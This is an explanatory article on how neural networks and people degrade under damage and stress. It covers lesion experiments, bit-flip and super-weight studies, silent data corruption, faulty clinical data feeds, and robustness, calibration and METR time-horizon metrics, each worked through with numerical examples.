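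Hinton and colleagues explained the idea with a network that turns a written word into a list of features of its meaning. In the middle layer, each unit responds to a set of words, such as all those that begin with "ca". An active unit votes for every feature that belongs to any word in its set, and a feature switches on only if all the active units vote for it. The features of "cat" always pass, because "cat" is in every active set. A wrong feature passes only if each of those sets happens to contain another word with that feature. The chance of this is

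f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1))^u,

where p is the share of words that have the feature, w is the number of words in each set, and u is the number of active units. The table uses p = 0.1 and w = 5.

| Active units left | 10 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given wrong feature passes | 0.002% | 0.007% | 0.5% | 12% | 34% |

Losing one unit nearly triples the chance of an error, but the chance is still tiny. Errors become common only when most of the units are lost. This tolerance depends on each feature adjusting its threshold to the number of units still active. If the threshold stayed at ten when only nine units were left, even the correct features would stay off.

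The researchers then trained a small network, with 20 units in the middle layer, to give the meanings of 20 three-letter words. It was right 99.9 per cent of the time. With one middle unit removed, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and the errors affected several words slightly. If each word had instead had its own unit, removing one unit would have wiped out one word completely, causing 500 errors in 10,000 tests if the tests covered all the words equally.

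In another test, Hinton and colleagues added noise to every connection to or from the middle layer, and accuracy fell from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. The network then relearned the words much faster than it had first learned them. When they retrained it on only some of the words, it also improved on the others, because all the words shared the same weights.

The individual errors were less graceful than the overall error rate. In 83 of the 140 cases, the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word. Connections between the features pulled a damaged pattern towards the nearest familiar one, so the output was often complete but wrong, whereas under Marr's principle it should have been a partial answer. Hinton and colleagues compared this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, in which someone who sees the word "peach" may say "apricot". The comparison shows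 that a distributed network can make errors that look human, but it does not show that brains store words this way.

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, used a network to study patients who lose knowledge of one category, such as living things, after brain damage. They divided the network's knowledge into visual and functional parts, and showed that this division could account for such selective losses. So distributed storage doesn't guarantee that damage will cause only a mild loss across all knowledge. Hinton and colleagues had allowed for this, since they expected a brain or a large network to have separate modules, with knowledge distributed only within each one.

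### One wrong bit in a stored number

The lesion experiments removed units or added noise to connections. Computers can fail in another way, because they store each weight as a string of bits (zeros and ones) and a fault can flip one of them. A common format uses 32 bits, with one for the sign (s), eight for the exponent (e) and 23 for the fraction (m):

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m ÷ 2^23).

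For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and m is 0. In binary, 126 is 01111110. Flipping the first digit gives 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127.

| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Last exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1 |
| Second exponent bit (1 to 0) | about 0.00000000000000000003 |
| First exponent bit (0 to 1) | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

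*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule that errors in a weight's fraction bits have a limited effect, whereas flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by a power of two, up to 2^128. Most weights in a trained network lie between −2 and 2, and the first exponent bit of any weight in that range is a 0, which a fault can flip to 1. If a unit multiplies one input by 1.7 × 10^38 and adds the result to a hundred ordinary contributions, those hundred have practically no effect on the sum.

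Storing weights as 8-bit integers limits the damage a flipped bit can do. An 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and the computer multiplies it by a scale to recover the weight. With a scale of 0.01, the network stores a weight of 0.5 as 50. Flipping the last bit changes the weight by 0.01. Flipping the sign bit changes it the most, turning 50 into −78 and the weight into −0.78. *SANAI* (2026) points out that a sign flip moves a weight by half the format's range, and every other flip moves it by less. In floating-point form, a single flip could change the same weight by 38 orders of magnitude.

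This protection covers only the integers. A network stored this way usually keeps some values in floating point, such as the scale of 0.01, and an error in a scale changes every weight that uses it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) compared single random bit flips in the two kinds of stored value. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the median flip in a high-precision value reduced accuracy by 75 points, while the median flip in an integer weight did not reduce it at all.

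### Half the weights have a dangerous bit

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how often a single flipped bit does serious harm in 19 image classifiers. In the eight that recognised handwritten digits, they flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, and tested the network after each flip. This would have taken too long for the larger networks (about 942 days for one of them), so they tested only exponent bits in those, and only a sample of the weights in the largest. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent of its original value, such as from 80 per cent to below 72.

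In most of the networks, between 40 and 50 per cent of the weights were vulnerable. Most networks also had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit wiped out over 90 per cent of the network's accuracy. The researchers called this "graceless degradation". In the five networks where they checked the direction of the flips, every harmful flip changed a 0 to a 1, because only those flips can make a weight enormous.

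Hong and colleagues found that doubling the width of a network's layers did not make it safer, as about 50 per cent of its weights remained vulnerable. Spreading knowledge over more connections limits the damage from losing one, because the loss removes only what that connection contributed. But a corrupted weight can add a signal larger than all the others combined, and adding more connections doesn't prevent this.

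The damage depends more on what the next step of the computation does with an enormous signal. A ReLU turns negative signals into zero, so it blocks many of the huge negative ones. When the researchers replaced it with a function that lets negative signals through, the vulnerable share rose from 50 to 99 per cent. Capping the signals in another network cut the share from 47 to 3 per cent.

These results seem to contradict earlier work by Qin and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues cite. In that work, random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5 per cent. The results differ partly because a vulnerable weight usually has only one or two dangerous bits out of 32. Hong and colleagues estimate that a random flip in one large network has a 1.3 per cent or slightly higher chance of doing serious harm. But at that rate, 2,600 flips would include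 about 34 harmful ones, so the errors in the earlier work were presumably milder than random flips in 32-bit numbers.

Because harmful flips are rare, an average over many damaged networks can also hide sudden failures, just as an average over many athletes can hide sudden failures under pressure. If each flip has a 1.3 per cent chance of doing serious harm, about 12 per cent of networks will have suffered at least one harmful flip after 10 random flips, 48 per cent after 50 and 73 per cent after 100.

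### Small errors in important places

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that flipping the signs of two particular weights cut the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 99.8 per cent. Two sign errors also cut the accuracy of a large language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, from 78 per cent to zero. Yet in many of the 48 image classifiers they tested, flipping as many as 100,000 signs at random did not consistently reduce accuracy. Hong and colleagues had thought that flipping a sign could not do severe damage, because it changes a typical weight by 2 at most, but they had not tested sign bits in their largest networks.

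The position of the weight explains much of the difference. The first layers of an image classifier contain small filters that detect simple features such as edges. One standard filter for horizontal edges multiplies three rows of pixels by these weights:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle row | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Suppose a white pixel is 1 and a black pixel is 0. If the top row is white and the rest is black, the filter gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which signals an edge. On a plain white patch, the positive and negative weights cancel and it gives 0. If the filter's top-row weight of 2 becomes −2, it gives 0 for the edge and −4 for the plain white patch. It no longer responds to the edge but responds strongly to a blank surface, even though no weight has become unusually large.

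Every later layer works from the output of these filters, so an early error affects everything that follows. In the ShuffleNetV2 network, a single sign error in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 93.9 per cent, while one in the last ten layers reduced it by only 0.01 per cent. Galil and colleagues picked large weights in both cases, so the figures don't represent typical errors.

### The weight that a language model cannot lose

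The most extreme example of a critical weight comes from *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Setting one weight to zero in Llama-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, turned its output into gibberish. For comparison, the researchers kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests, and perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between.

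| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

Several of the tests are multiple choice, so an average of 35 per cent is close to guessing. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with 81.4 per cent probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9 per cent.

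Yu and colleagues traced how one number can matter so much. In an early layer, the super weight multiplies a signal that is already large, producing an enormous value. Connections that skip over layers carry this value unchanged through the rest of the network. Among other effects, the value lowers the probability of very common words such as "the", so when it shrinks, those words dominate the output. Sun and colleagues had already found, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, that a few such values can be 100,000 times larger than others, stay almost the same whatever the input, and act as constants that the model cannot do without.

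The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. When they removed the super weight but restored the enormous value where it first appears, average accuracy recovered only to about 50 per cent, so the super weight must also do something else.

A later test supports the original finding but leaves uncertain how widely it applies. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the published super weights to zero in five models, one to six weights in each, and perplexity rose by a factor of hundreds or more in all five. In one model, the same few weights produced the largest internal values on every one of 1,000 passages, so their importance doesn't depend on a particular prompt. The damage did depend on the measure, because a model that can no longer write a sentence can often still pick the best of four fixed answers.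 OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from about 10 to 42,024, but its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent.

The same researchers then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, and this had no effect. They conclude that the effect seen earlier is not universal, but the five models may have super weights elsewhere. Yu and colleagues had already found that Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest, and they located super weights by the enormous values these weights produce. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of many subnetworks, show a related pattern. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these subnetworks are pivotal.

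### How random damage misses it

Suppose two networks each produce a total signal of 10 and give the right answer if the total stays above 5. In the first, 1,000 connections contribute 0.01 each. In the second, 1,000 connections contribute 0.004 each and one more contributes 6. A fault removes ten connections at random.

The first network's total drops to 9.9. The second network's total also averages 9.9, but it varies with where the fault falls. In about 99 cases out of 100, the fault misses the large connection and the total is 9.96. In the remaining case, the fault removes that connection, the total falls to just under 4 and the answer is wrong. The first network can lose any 499 connections and still answer correctly, while the second fails if it loses that one. Someone who damaged the second network only a few times, or looked only at its average output, would miss this difference.

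In a model with seven billion weights, removing 100,000 at random has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of hitting one super weight. Engineers who prune a model, removing weights to make it smaller, are even less likely to hit one because they usually remove the smallest weights first. Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Jaiswal and colleagues that pruned 30 to 50 per cent of a model's weights this way without retraining. That shows how much of the network is dispensable, but it is weak evidence about accidental damage, which doesn't spare the large weights. Even careful pruning has a sharp limit beyond which performance collapses, so its degradation curve looks like that of the brittle system A.

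### Hardware that gives wrong answers silently

A processor can also make an arithmetic mistake without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is a particular concern in training large language models, because training uses thousands of processors for weeks or months. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by the developers of Google's Gemini that such events could affect training every one to two weeks.

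In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared training on healthy machines with training on faulty ones that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. The errors varied by machine and were usually small, but some models still ended up with different weights, and on some machines the training loss (the model's measured error) suddenly jumped.

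The size of an error is a poor guide to its eventual harm. *TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. Suppose, as a simplified example, that each training step halves the distance between a weight and its best value. A single error that pushes the weight 4 units away leaves it only 0.004 units away after ten more steps. If a faulty processor instead adds 0.1 at every step, the weight settles 0.2 units from its best value. Each repeated error is one-fortieth the size of the single one, but together they do more lasting harm. Real training has many possible end points, so a single large error can also send a model towards a different one.

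Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, looked for signs of harmful errors in the updates. When their method flagged an update, the system repeated the latest training step. This worked well on language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The method is better suited to errors that show up at once than to a bias that is tiny at every step.

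### Faults in the data feed

A network with perfect weights can still fail if the software around it gives it the wrong data. Suppose a hospital model calculates a patient's risk as 2 × lactate + 5 and alerts a nurse if the result is above 10. Lactate is a blood measurement that tends to rise in severe infection, and the 5 comes from other measurements. A patient with a lactate of 4 scores 13, which triggers an alert. If the laboratory feed fails and the software fills the gap with a normal value of 1, the same patient scores 7 and the nurse isn't alerted.

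Distributed storage can't help here because the missing fact never reached the network. A second copy of the model doesn't help either if it uses the same feed. The fault also affects every patient at once. The other measurements limit the loss only if they carry some of the same information, as a fast pulse or low blood pressure might.

Marking the value as missing can lead the model to underestimate risk. In ordinary records, a lactate result is often missing because the doctor saw no reason to order the test. A model trained on those records may therefore learn that a missing result means low risk. When the feed fails, it will count the missing result as a sign of low risk for every patient.

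A changed unit is harder to spot because the software still receives a number. Some laboratories report blood glucose in millimoles per litre and others in milligrams per decilitre, which gives a figure about 18 times larger. If a laboratory switches to milligrams without telling anyone, a normal reading of 5.5 becomes 99. A range check with an upper limit of 50 will reject this. But a dangerously low reading of 2.2 becomes 40, which passes the check. The model then treats the patient as having dangerously high glucose, which calls for the opposite treatment. The software therefore also needs to check the unit itself, or detect a sudden shift in most of the day's readings.

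### Range checks and error-correcting memory

Range checks also work inside a network. Capping its internal signals, as Hong and colleagues did, prevents one corrupted weight from overwhelming the rest. But a developer may have to retrain the network with the cap in place, and a cap set too low could cut off the very large values that some language models need.

Error-correcting memory repairs the stored bits. A simple version arranges four bits in a square and adds a check bit to each row and column so that each has an even number of ones.

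| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Check bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Check bit | 0 | 1 | |

If a fault turns the 0 in row 1 into a 1, row 1 and column 2 each have an odd number of ones. The bit where they cross must be wrong, so the memory flips it back. Server memory commonly uses a code that needs fewer check bits, eight for every 64 bits of data, and can correct one flipped bit and detect two. The code can't correct a processor's faulty arithmetic, and if a glucose reading is entered in the wrong unit, the code will preserve the error.

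Because the damage is concentrated, protecting part of a network may be enough. Galil and colleagues found that guarding a small fraction of the sign bits made networks much more resistant to sign errors. In an image classifier, *SANAI* traced most of the potential damage to 1 per cent of the weights. Protecting the layers that contained those weights, about a quarter of the network, was enough to cope with errors in 6 per cent of the stored bits, and protecting more of the network didn't help further. But the test assumed that errors struck only the protected layers, so it doesn't show what would happen if they also struck elsewhere.

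A hospital can also run stored cases with known answers through the model every hour. If the model has lost a critical weight, its answers will probably be so poor that staff notice immediately. Milder damage, like the gradual decline of system B, is much easier to miss. Stored cases also bypass the live feed, so the model would pass this test even on the night the lactate results stopped arriving.

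## How degradation and brittleness are measured

When a hospital runs test cases through a model, the average score alone can be misleading because systems that degrade differently can have the same average. Systems A and B, the brittle and graceful systems compared earlier, both average 74 per cent over stress levels 1 to 5. So does a system C that scores 95 per cent without stress and loses 7 points at every level.

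| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, levels 1 to 5 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Average loss per level, 0 to 5 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 7 |
| Largest loss in one step | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Lowest score | 41 | 66 | 60 |

The average is the right measure for someone who expects all five levels equally often and cares only about total errors. The slope, or average loss per level, differs among the three systems but can't distinguish a collapse from a steady decline, because a system that lost 10.8 points at every step would have the same slope as A. Only the largest drop identifies A's collapse. The lowest score measures how poor performance gets within the range tested, but not how suddenly it falls.

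The largest drop is also the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. With 100 cases per level, the difference between two scores near 75 per cent has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. Even B would probably show a drop of more than 4 points somewhere, because chance usually inflates the largest of five noisy drops. Chance could hardly produce a drop of 42 points, but detecting smaller collapses takes many more cases at each level.

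### Human curves and their slopes

Psychologists have long drawn a version of the degradation curve called the psychometric function. It plots a person's share of correct answers against the strength of a signal, so stress increases from right to left. A common formula is

share correct = g + (1 − g − l) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where x is the strength of the signal, g is the share a person would get right by guessing, and l is the lapse rate, which keeps the curve below 100 per cent even when the signal is obvious. The threshold, m, is the strength at which the curve is halfway up, and k determines how steep it is.

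Suppose two radiologists each have to say which of two scans contains a nodule. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and both radiologists have an l of 0.02 and a threshold of 10 on a contrast scale.

| Contrast of the nodule | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow curve (k = 0.5) | 55.7% | 62.9% | 74% | 85.1% | 92.3% |
| Steep curve (k = 2) | 50.0% | 50.9% | 74% | 97.1% | 98.0% |

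The radiologist with the steep curve is much better than the other at a contrast of 12 but is practically guessing at 8. Reporting only their thresholds would make the two look identical.

The lapse rate matters even when only the slope is of interest. Without l in the formula, the curve has to come very close to 100 per cent for obvious nodules, so one careless mistake on an easy scan counts as strong evidence against a steep curve and makes the fitted slope too shallow.

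Researchers can also count lapses, as they do in the vigilance test, but the counts are noisy. One session produces a little over 100 responses, so a person whose true lapse rate is 3 per cent will average about three lapses per session, and anywhere from none to seven would be unremarkable. A rise from three lapses in one session to six in the next is therefore weak evidence that someone has become less alert.

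### Separating ability from caution

A nurse who flags fewer urgent patients late at night may have become worse at recognising them, or just more reluctant to call anyone urgent. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each patient produces an impression of urgency, that these impressions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the nurse flags everyone above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves:

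d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of urgent patients she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-urgent patients she flags. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

| | Urgent patients flagged | Other patients flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Late, more reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| Late, less able | 69% | 31% | 1 |

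In both late-night rows she misses almost a third of urgent patients. If she has only become more reluctant to flag patients, the hospital can ask her to lower her cut-off, but if she is less able to tell urgent patients from non-urgent ones, she needs rest or help. Simple accuracy would be a bad guide. When one patient in ten is urgent, the reluctant nurse's accuracy rises from 84 to 91 per cent, because most of the patients she no longer flags did not need flagging.

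People can also protect their accuracy by slowing down. A speed-accuracy curve shows how sensitivity grows with the time a person has to respond:

d′ = a × (1 − e^(−r(t − t₀))),

where t is the time allowed, t₀ is the minimum time for any useful answer, r is the rate of improvement and a is the best the person can do. Take a = 2 and t₀ = 0.3 seconds, and suppose tiredness halves r from 2 to 1. A rested person reaches a d′ of 1.26 after 0.8 seconds. The tired person reaches the same level after 1.3 seconds, so an untimed test might find no loss of accuracy at all. With a deadline of 0.8 seconds, the tired person's d′ is only 0.79.

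### Corruption error

Image researchers commonly measure degradation with two scores from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their test applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and pixelation, to a standard set of photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruption error for one kind of corruption is

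CE = sum of the model's error rates at levels 1 to 5 ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1 to 5.

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, serves as a baseline so that corruptions which are hard for any model, such as fog, don't dominate the total. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's error rate on clean pictures first:

relative CE = sum of (model's error − its clean error) ÷ sum of (AlexNet's error − its clean error).

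A's five error rates add up to 130 points, and so do B's. With B as the baseline instead of AlexNet, A therefore has a corruption error of 130 ÷ 130 = 1, as if the two systems were equally good. A's relative score is (130 − 5 × 5) ÷ (130 − 5 × 15) = 105 ÷ 55, or about 1.9, which correctly shows that A loses nearly twice as much accuracy as B. But C, which declines evenly, also scores 1.9. Both measures add up the error rates at the five levels, so neither can detect a sudden drop.

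The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about progress. The table gives averages over all 15 corruptions, as percentages of AlexNet's score.

| Model | Error on clean pictures | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

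ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but its accuracy drops slightly more between clean and corrupted pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted pictures until then had come from better accuracy in general. Some other designs did better on both measures, and DenseNet-121 beat ResNet-50 on corrupted pictures despite making more errors on clean ones.

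The relative score is flawed when used alone, because a model that guesses at random has no accuracy to lose and so gets a perfect score of zero. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses simpler versions of both scores without a baseline. By these measures, A and B each have an average error of 26 per cent, and stress raises A's error by 21 points and B's by 11. These figures are easier to interpret, but averaging them over many corruptions gives more weight to the difficult ones.

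Either score is informative only if the model was not trained on the corruptions in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on them because earlier work had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a model for other kinds.

### Counting changed answers

A flip rate measures how often a small change to the input changes the answer. It needs no answer key, which is useful in a hospital where nobody yet knows the correct diagnosis. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by shifting one pixel at a time, and calculated

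flip probability = number of changed answers ÷ number of comparisons between neighbouring frames.

When the pictures gradually changed in size, the classifier ResNet-18 gave different answers for 15.6 per cent of pairs of neighbouring frames. At that rate, its answer for the same object would change nearly five times over 30 steps.

The measured flip rate depends on which versions the researcher compares. Suppose a model rates a triage note and four rewordings of it as urgent, urgent, not urgent, urgent and urgent, in that order. Comparing each version with the one before it gives two flips in four comparisons, but comparing each rewording with the original gives one in four. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared consecutive frames of an image sequence for gradual changes, and compared each frame with the clean original for random noise, where the frames have no natural order.

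A model with a low flip rate, meaning that its answers rarely change when the input changes slightly, can still be wrong. For example, a model that rates every patient as urgent never flips. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, a common training technique called batch normalisation made one network more accurate on corrupted pictures, but its answers changed more often from frame to frame.

### The latent flip rate for clinical notes

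Vijayaraj (2025), in *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, proposed looking for flips beneath the surface of the text. A separate language model first converts each clinical note into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. A standard technique compresses the list to 30 or 40 numbers, and a simple classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from them. The latent diagnosis flip rate is then

LDFR = number of altered notes that the classifier assigns to a different diagnosis ÷ number of altered notes.

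A medical note might cross the boundary between two diagnoses even when its wording has hardly changed. Vijayaraj altered up to 100 per cent of the medical terms in each note by hiding them, negating them, replacing them with synonyms, or changing numbers by 5 to 15 per cent. He used 90 real hospital notes and synthetic notes covering seven diagnoses.

The published figures don't fit the formula. An unaltered note can't have changed sides, so the flip rate must be zero.

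| Share of terms altered | 0% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms hidden | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Terms negated | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Numbers changed | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The figures start at 0.91 and fall as the changes get larger, just as a rate of agreement would. Vijayaraj interprets the fall from 91 to 55 per cent as a sign that the classifier no longer follows the tested model's diagnosis, which supports this reading. On the real notes, the figure was only about 0.69 before any alteration. If it measures agreement, the classifier matched the model's diagnoses poorly even on unaltered notes.

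More seriously, two of the four changes aren't true perturbations, because hiding "chest pain" or writing "no chest pain" can make a different diagnosis correct. Vijayaraj acknowledges that no clinician checked whether the altered notes warranted a new diagnosis. The synonyms are a fairer test, but for them it would be easier to interpret a simple count of how often the model's own diagnosis changes. The latent version could still give an early warning of instability, but the study doesn't show that it does.

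### The smallest change that works

For deliberate attacks, a natural measure is the size of the smallest input change that alters the model's answer. The linear model described earlier gave a chest scan a score of 2. Each of the scan's 1,000 pixels has a weight of size 0.1, so changing every pixel by d in the worst direction lowers the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × d = 100d. The answer changes once d passes 0.02.

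Researchers usually cannot calculate the smallest successful change exactly for a large network. An attack that succeeds with a change of 0.03 shows that the smallest is no larger than 0.03. A failed attack proves very little, since a better-adapted one may still succeed.

A certified radius is a distance within which a mathematical proof guarantees that no change to the input will alter the answer. If the certified radius is 0.01 and the best attack succeeds at 0.03, the smallest change that alters the answer is somewhere between the two.

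One way to obtain a certificate, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of s and the winning answer comes up in a share p of the copies, then

certified radius = s × z(p).

With s = 0.5, a share of 60 per cent gives a radius of 0.13 and a share of 90 per cent gives 0.64. The radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so 0.64 spread evenly over 1,000 pixels allows a change of only about 0.02 in each. In practice p is estimated from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also covers only the kind of change assumed in the proof, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not apply to a rotated scan. The guaranteed answer may also be wrong.

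### Why average and worst-case scores disagree

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each one occurs. Adversarial robustness is the model's accuracy under the most harmful change within a fixed limit.

Suppose there are 100 harmless ways to reword any triage note. One model gets 99 of the 100 wordings right for every patient. Another gets all 100 right for 80 per cent of patients and all 100 wrong for the rest.

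| | Average over wordings | Worst wording for each patient |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 99% | 0% |
| Second model | 80% | 80% |

The first model is much better for ordinary nurses but useless against someone who can try every wording. The worst-case score gets worse as the tester searches harder, so two worst-case scores are comparable only if the testers searched over the same changes with the same effort.

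A defence can fail against adversarial attacks but make a network more stable under ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a training method designed to stop such attacks. Attackers had already found a way round it, but it cut the average flip probability on ordinary changes by 41 per cent in one network.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

None of these scores shows whether a user could tell that the system was struggling. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting decisions into groups with similar stated confidence and calculating

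calibration error = sum over groups of (share of decisions in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct).

Researchers measure calibration under distribution shift by comparing stated confidence with accuracy at each level of shift. If system B always stated 85 per cent confidence, but its accuracy fell from 85 per cent on normal cases (level 0) to 66 per cent at level 5, its calibration error would rise from zero to 19 points. A test on normal cases alone would miss this increase.

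Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. Suppose two models each get 66 of 100 severe cases right. Model 1 states 66 per cent confidence every time. Model 2 states 90 per cent on 60 cases and gets 54 right, then states 30 per cent on the other 40 and gets 12 right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only Model 2's confidence helps identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

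This difference appears in a curve of error rate against the share of cases answered. If each model answers 60 cases and hands over the other 40, Model 1's expected error rate stays at 34 per cent because its 60 cases can only be chosen at random. Model 2 can keep its 60 high-confidence cases, which lowers its error rate to 10 per cent. The models also differ in discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Discrimination is 0.5 for Model 1 and 0.82 for Model 2. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0.22 for Model 1 and 0.14 for Model 2.

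### Length of task as a kind of stress

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long it would take a skilled person, which it measures or estimates. Its tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. At 80 per cent success, the horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

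Those two figures determine the whole curve. METR (2026) sets out the formula in an article on its modelling assumptions, and it is equivalent to

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β,

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets the slope. At 27 minutes, 80 per cent success means odds of 4 to 1. Since 289 minutes is 10.7 times as long as 27, 10.7^β must equal 4, so β is about 0.58. Doubling the length multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.58), or 0.67, so each doubling removes about a third of the odds.

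| Length of task | 27 min | 54 min | 1 h 48 min | 3 h 36 min | 7 h 12 min | 14 h 24 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 73% | 64% | 54% | 44% | 35% |

The average success rate falls by no more than about 10 points each time task length doubles. This seemingly very graceful decline may come from many sudden failures at different task lengths, just as a smooth average can come from athletes who collapse at different levels of arousal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average near 50 per cent.

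The shape of Opus 4.5's curve supports the same conclusion. If the model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of every task, a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual 80 per cent horizon is 27 minutes, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for the model, so it fails some short tasks but completes some long ones.

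That inference is tentative, because several features of METR's method also flatten the curve. Until March 2026, a penalty in its fitting procedure made every slope slightly too shallow. Occasional failures on very easy tasks have a larger effect, for the same reason that careless mistakes distort a psychometric function. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, but its 50 per cent horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. One of METR's alternative curves multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, which serves the same purpose as the lapse rate in the human formula.

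Errors in estimating how long tasks take blur the curve further. METR found that 80 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. With errors of that size, a model that passed every task shorter than four hours and failed every longer one would have failures at recorded lengths as short as one hour and successes at recorded lengths of up to 16 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. On the larger set, the estimated 50 per cent horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes.

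A smooth formula can also hide an abrupt drop in the data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60 per cent of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four. The model's ability could fall suddenly as tasks get longer, but with so few tasks the drop could equally reflect the kind of task in the longer range.

Critics disagree about how to handle variation between tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims that the 80 per cent horizons are off by an order of magnitude. Barry argues that METR's simpler curve should already account for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, because they affect its slope. Whichever view is right, the slopes of individual models deserve little weight, because in METR's own comparison a formula with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better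 than one that gave each model its own. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the slope, β, that Opus 4.5 degrades more gracefully than its rivals.

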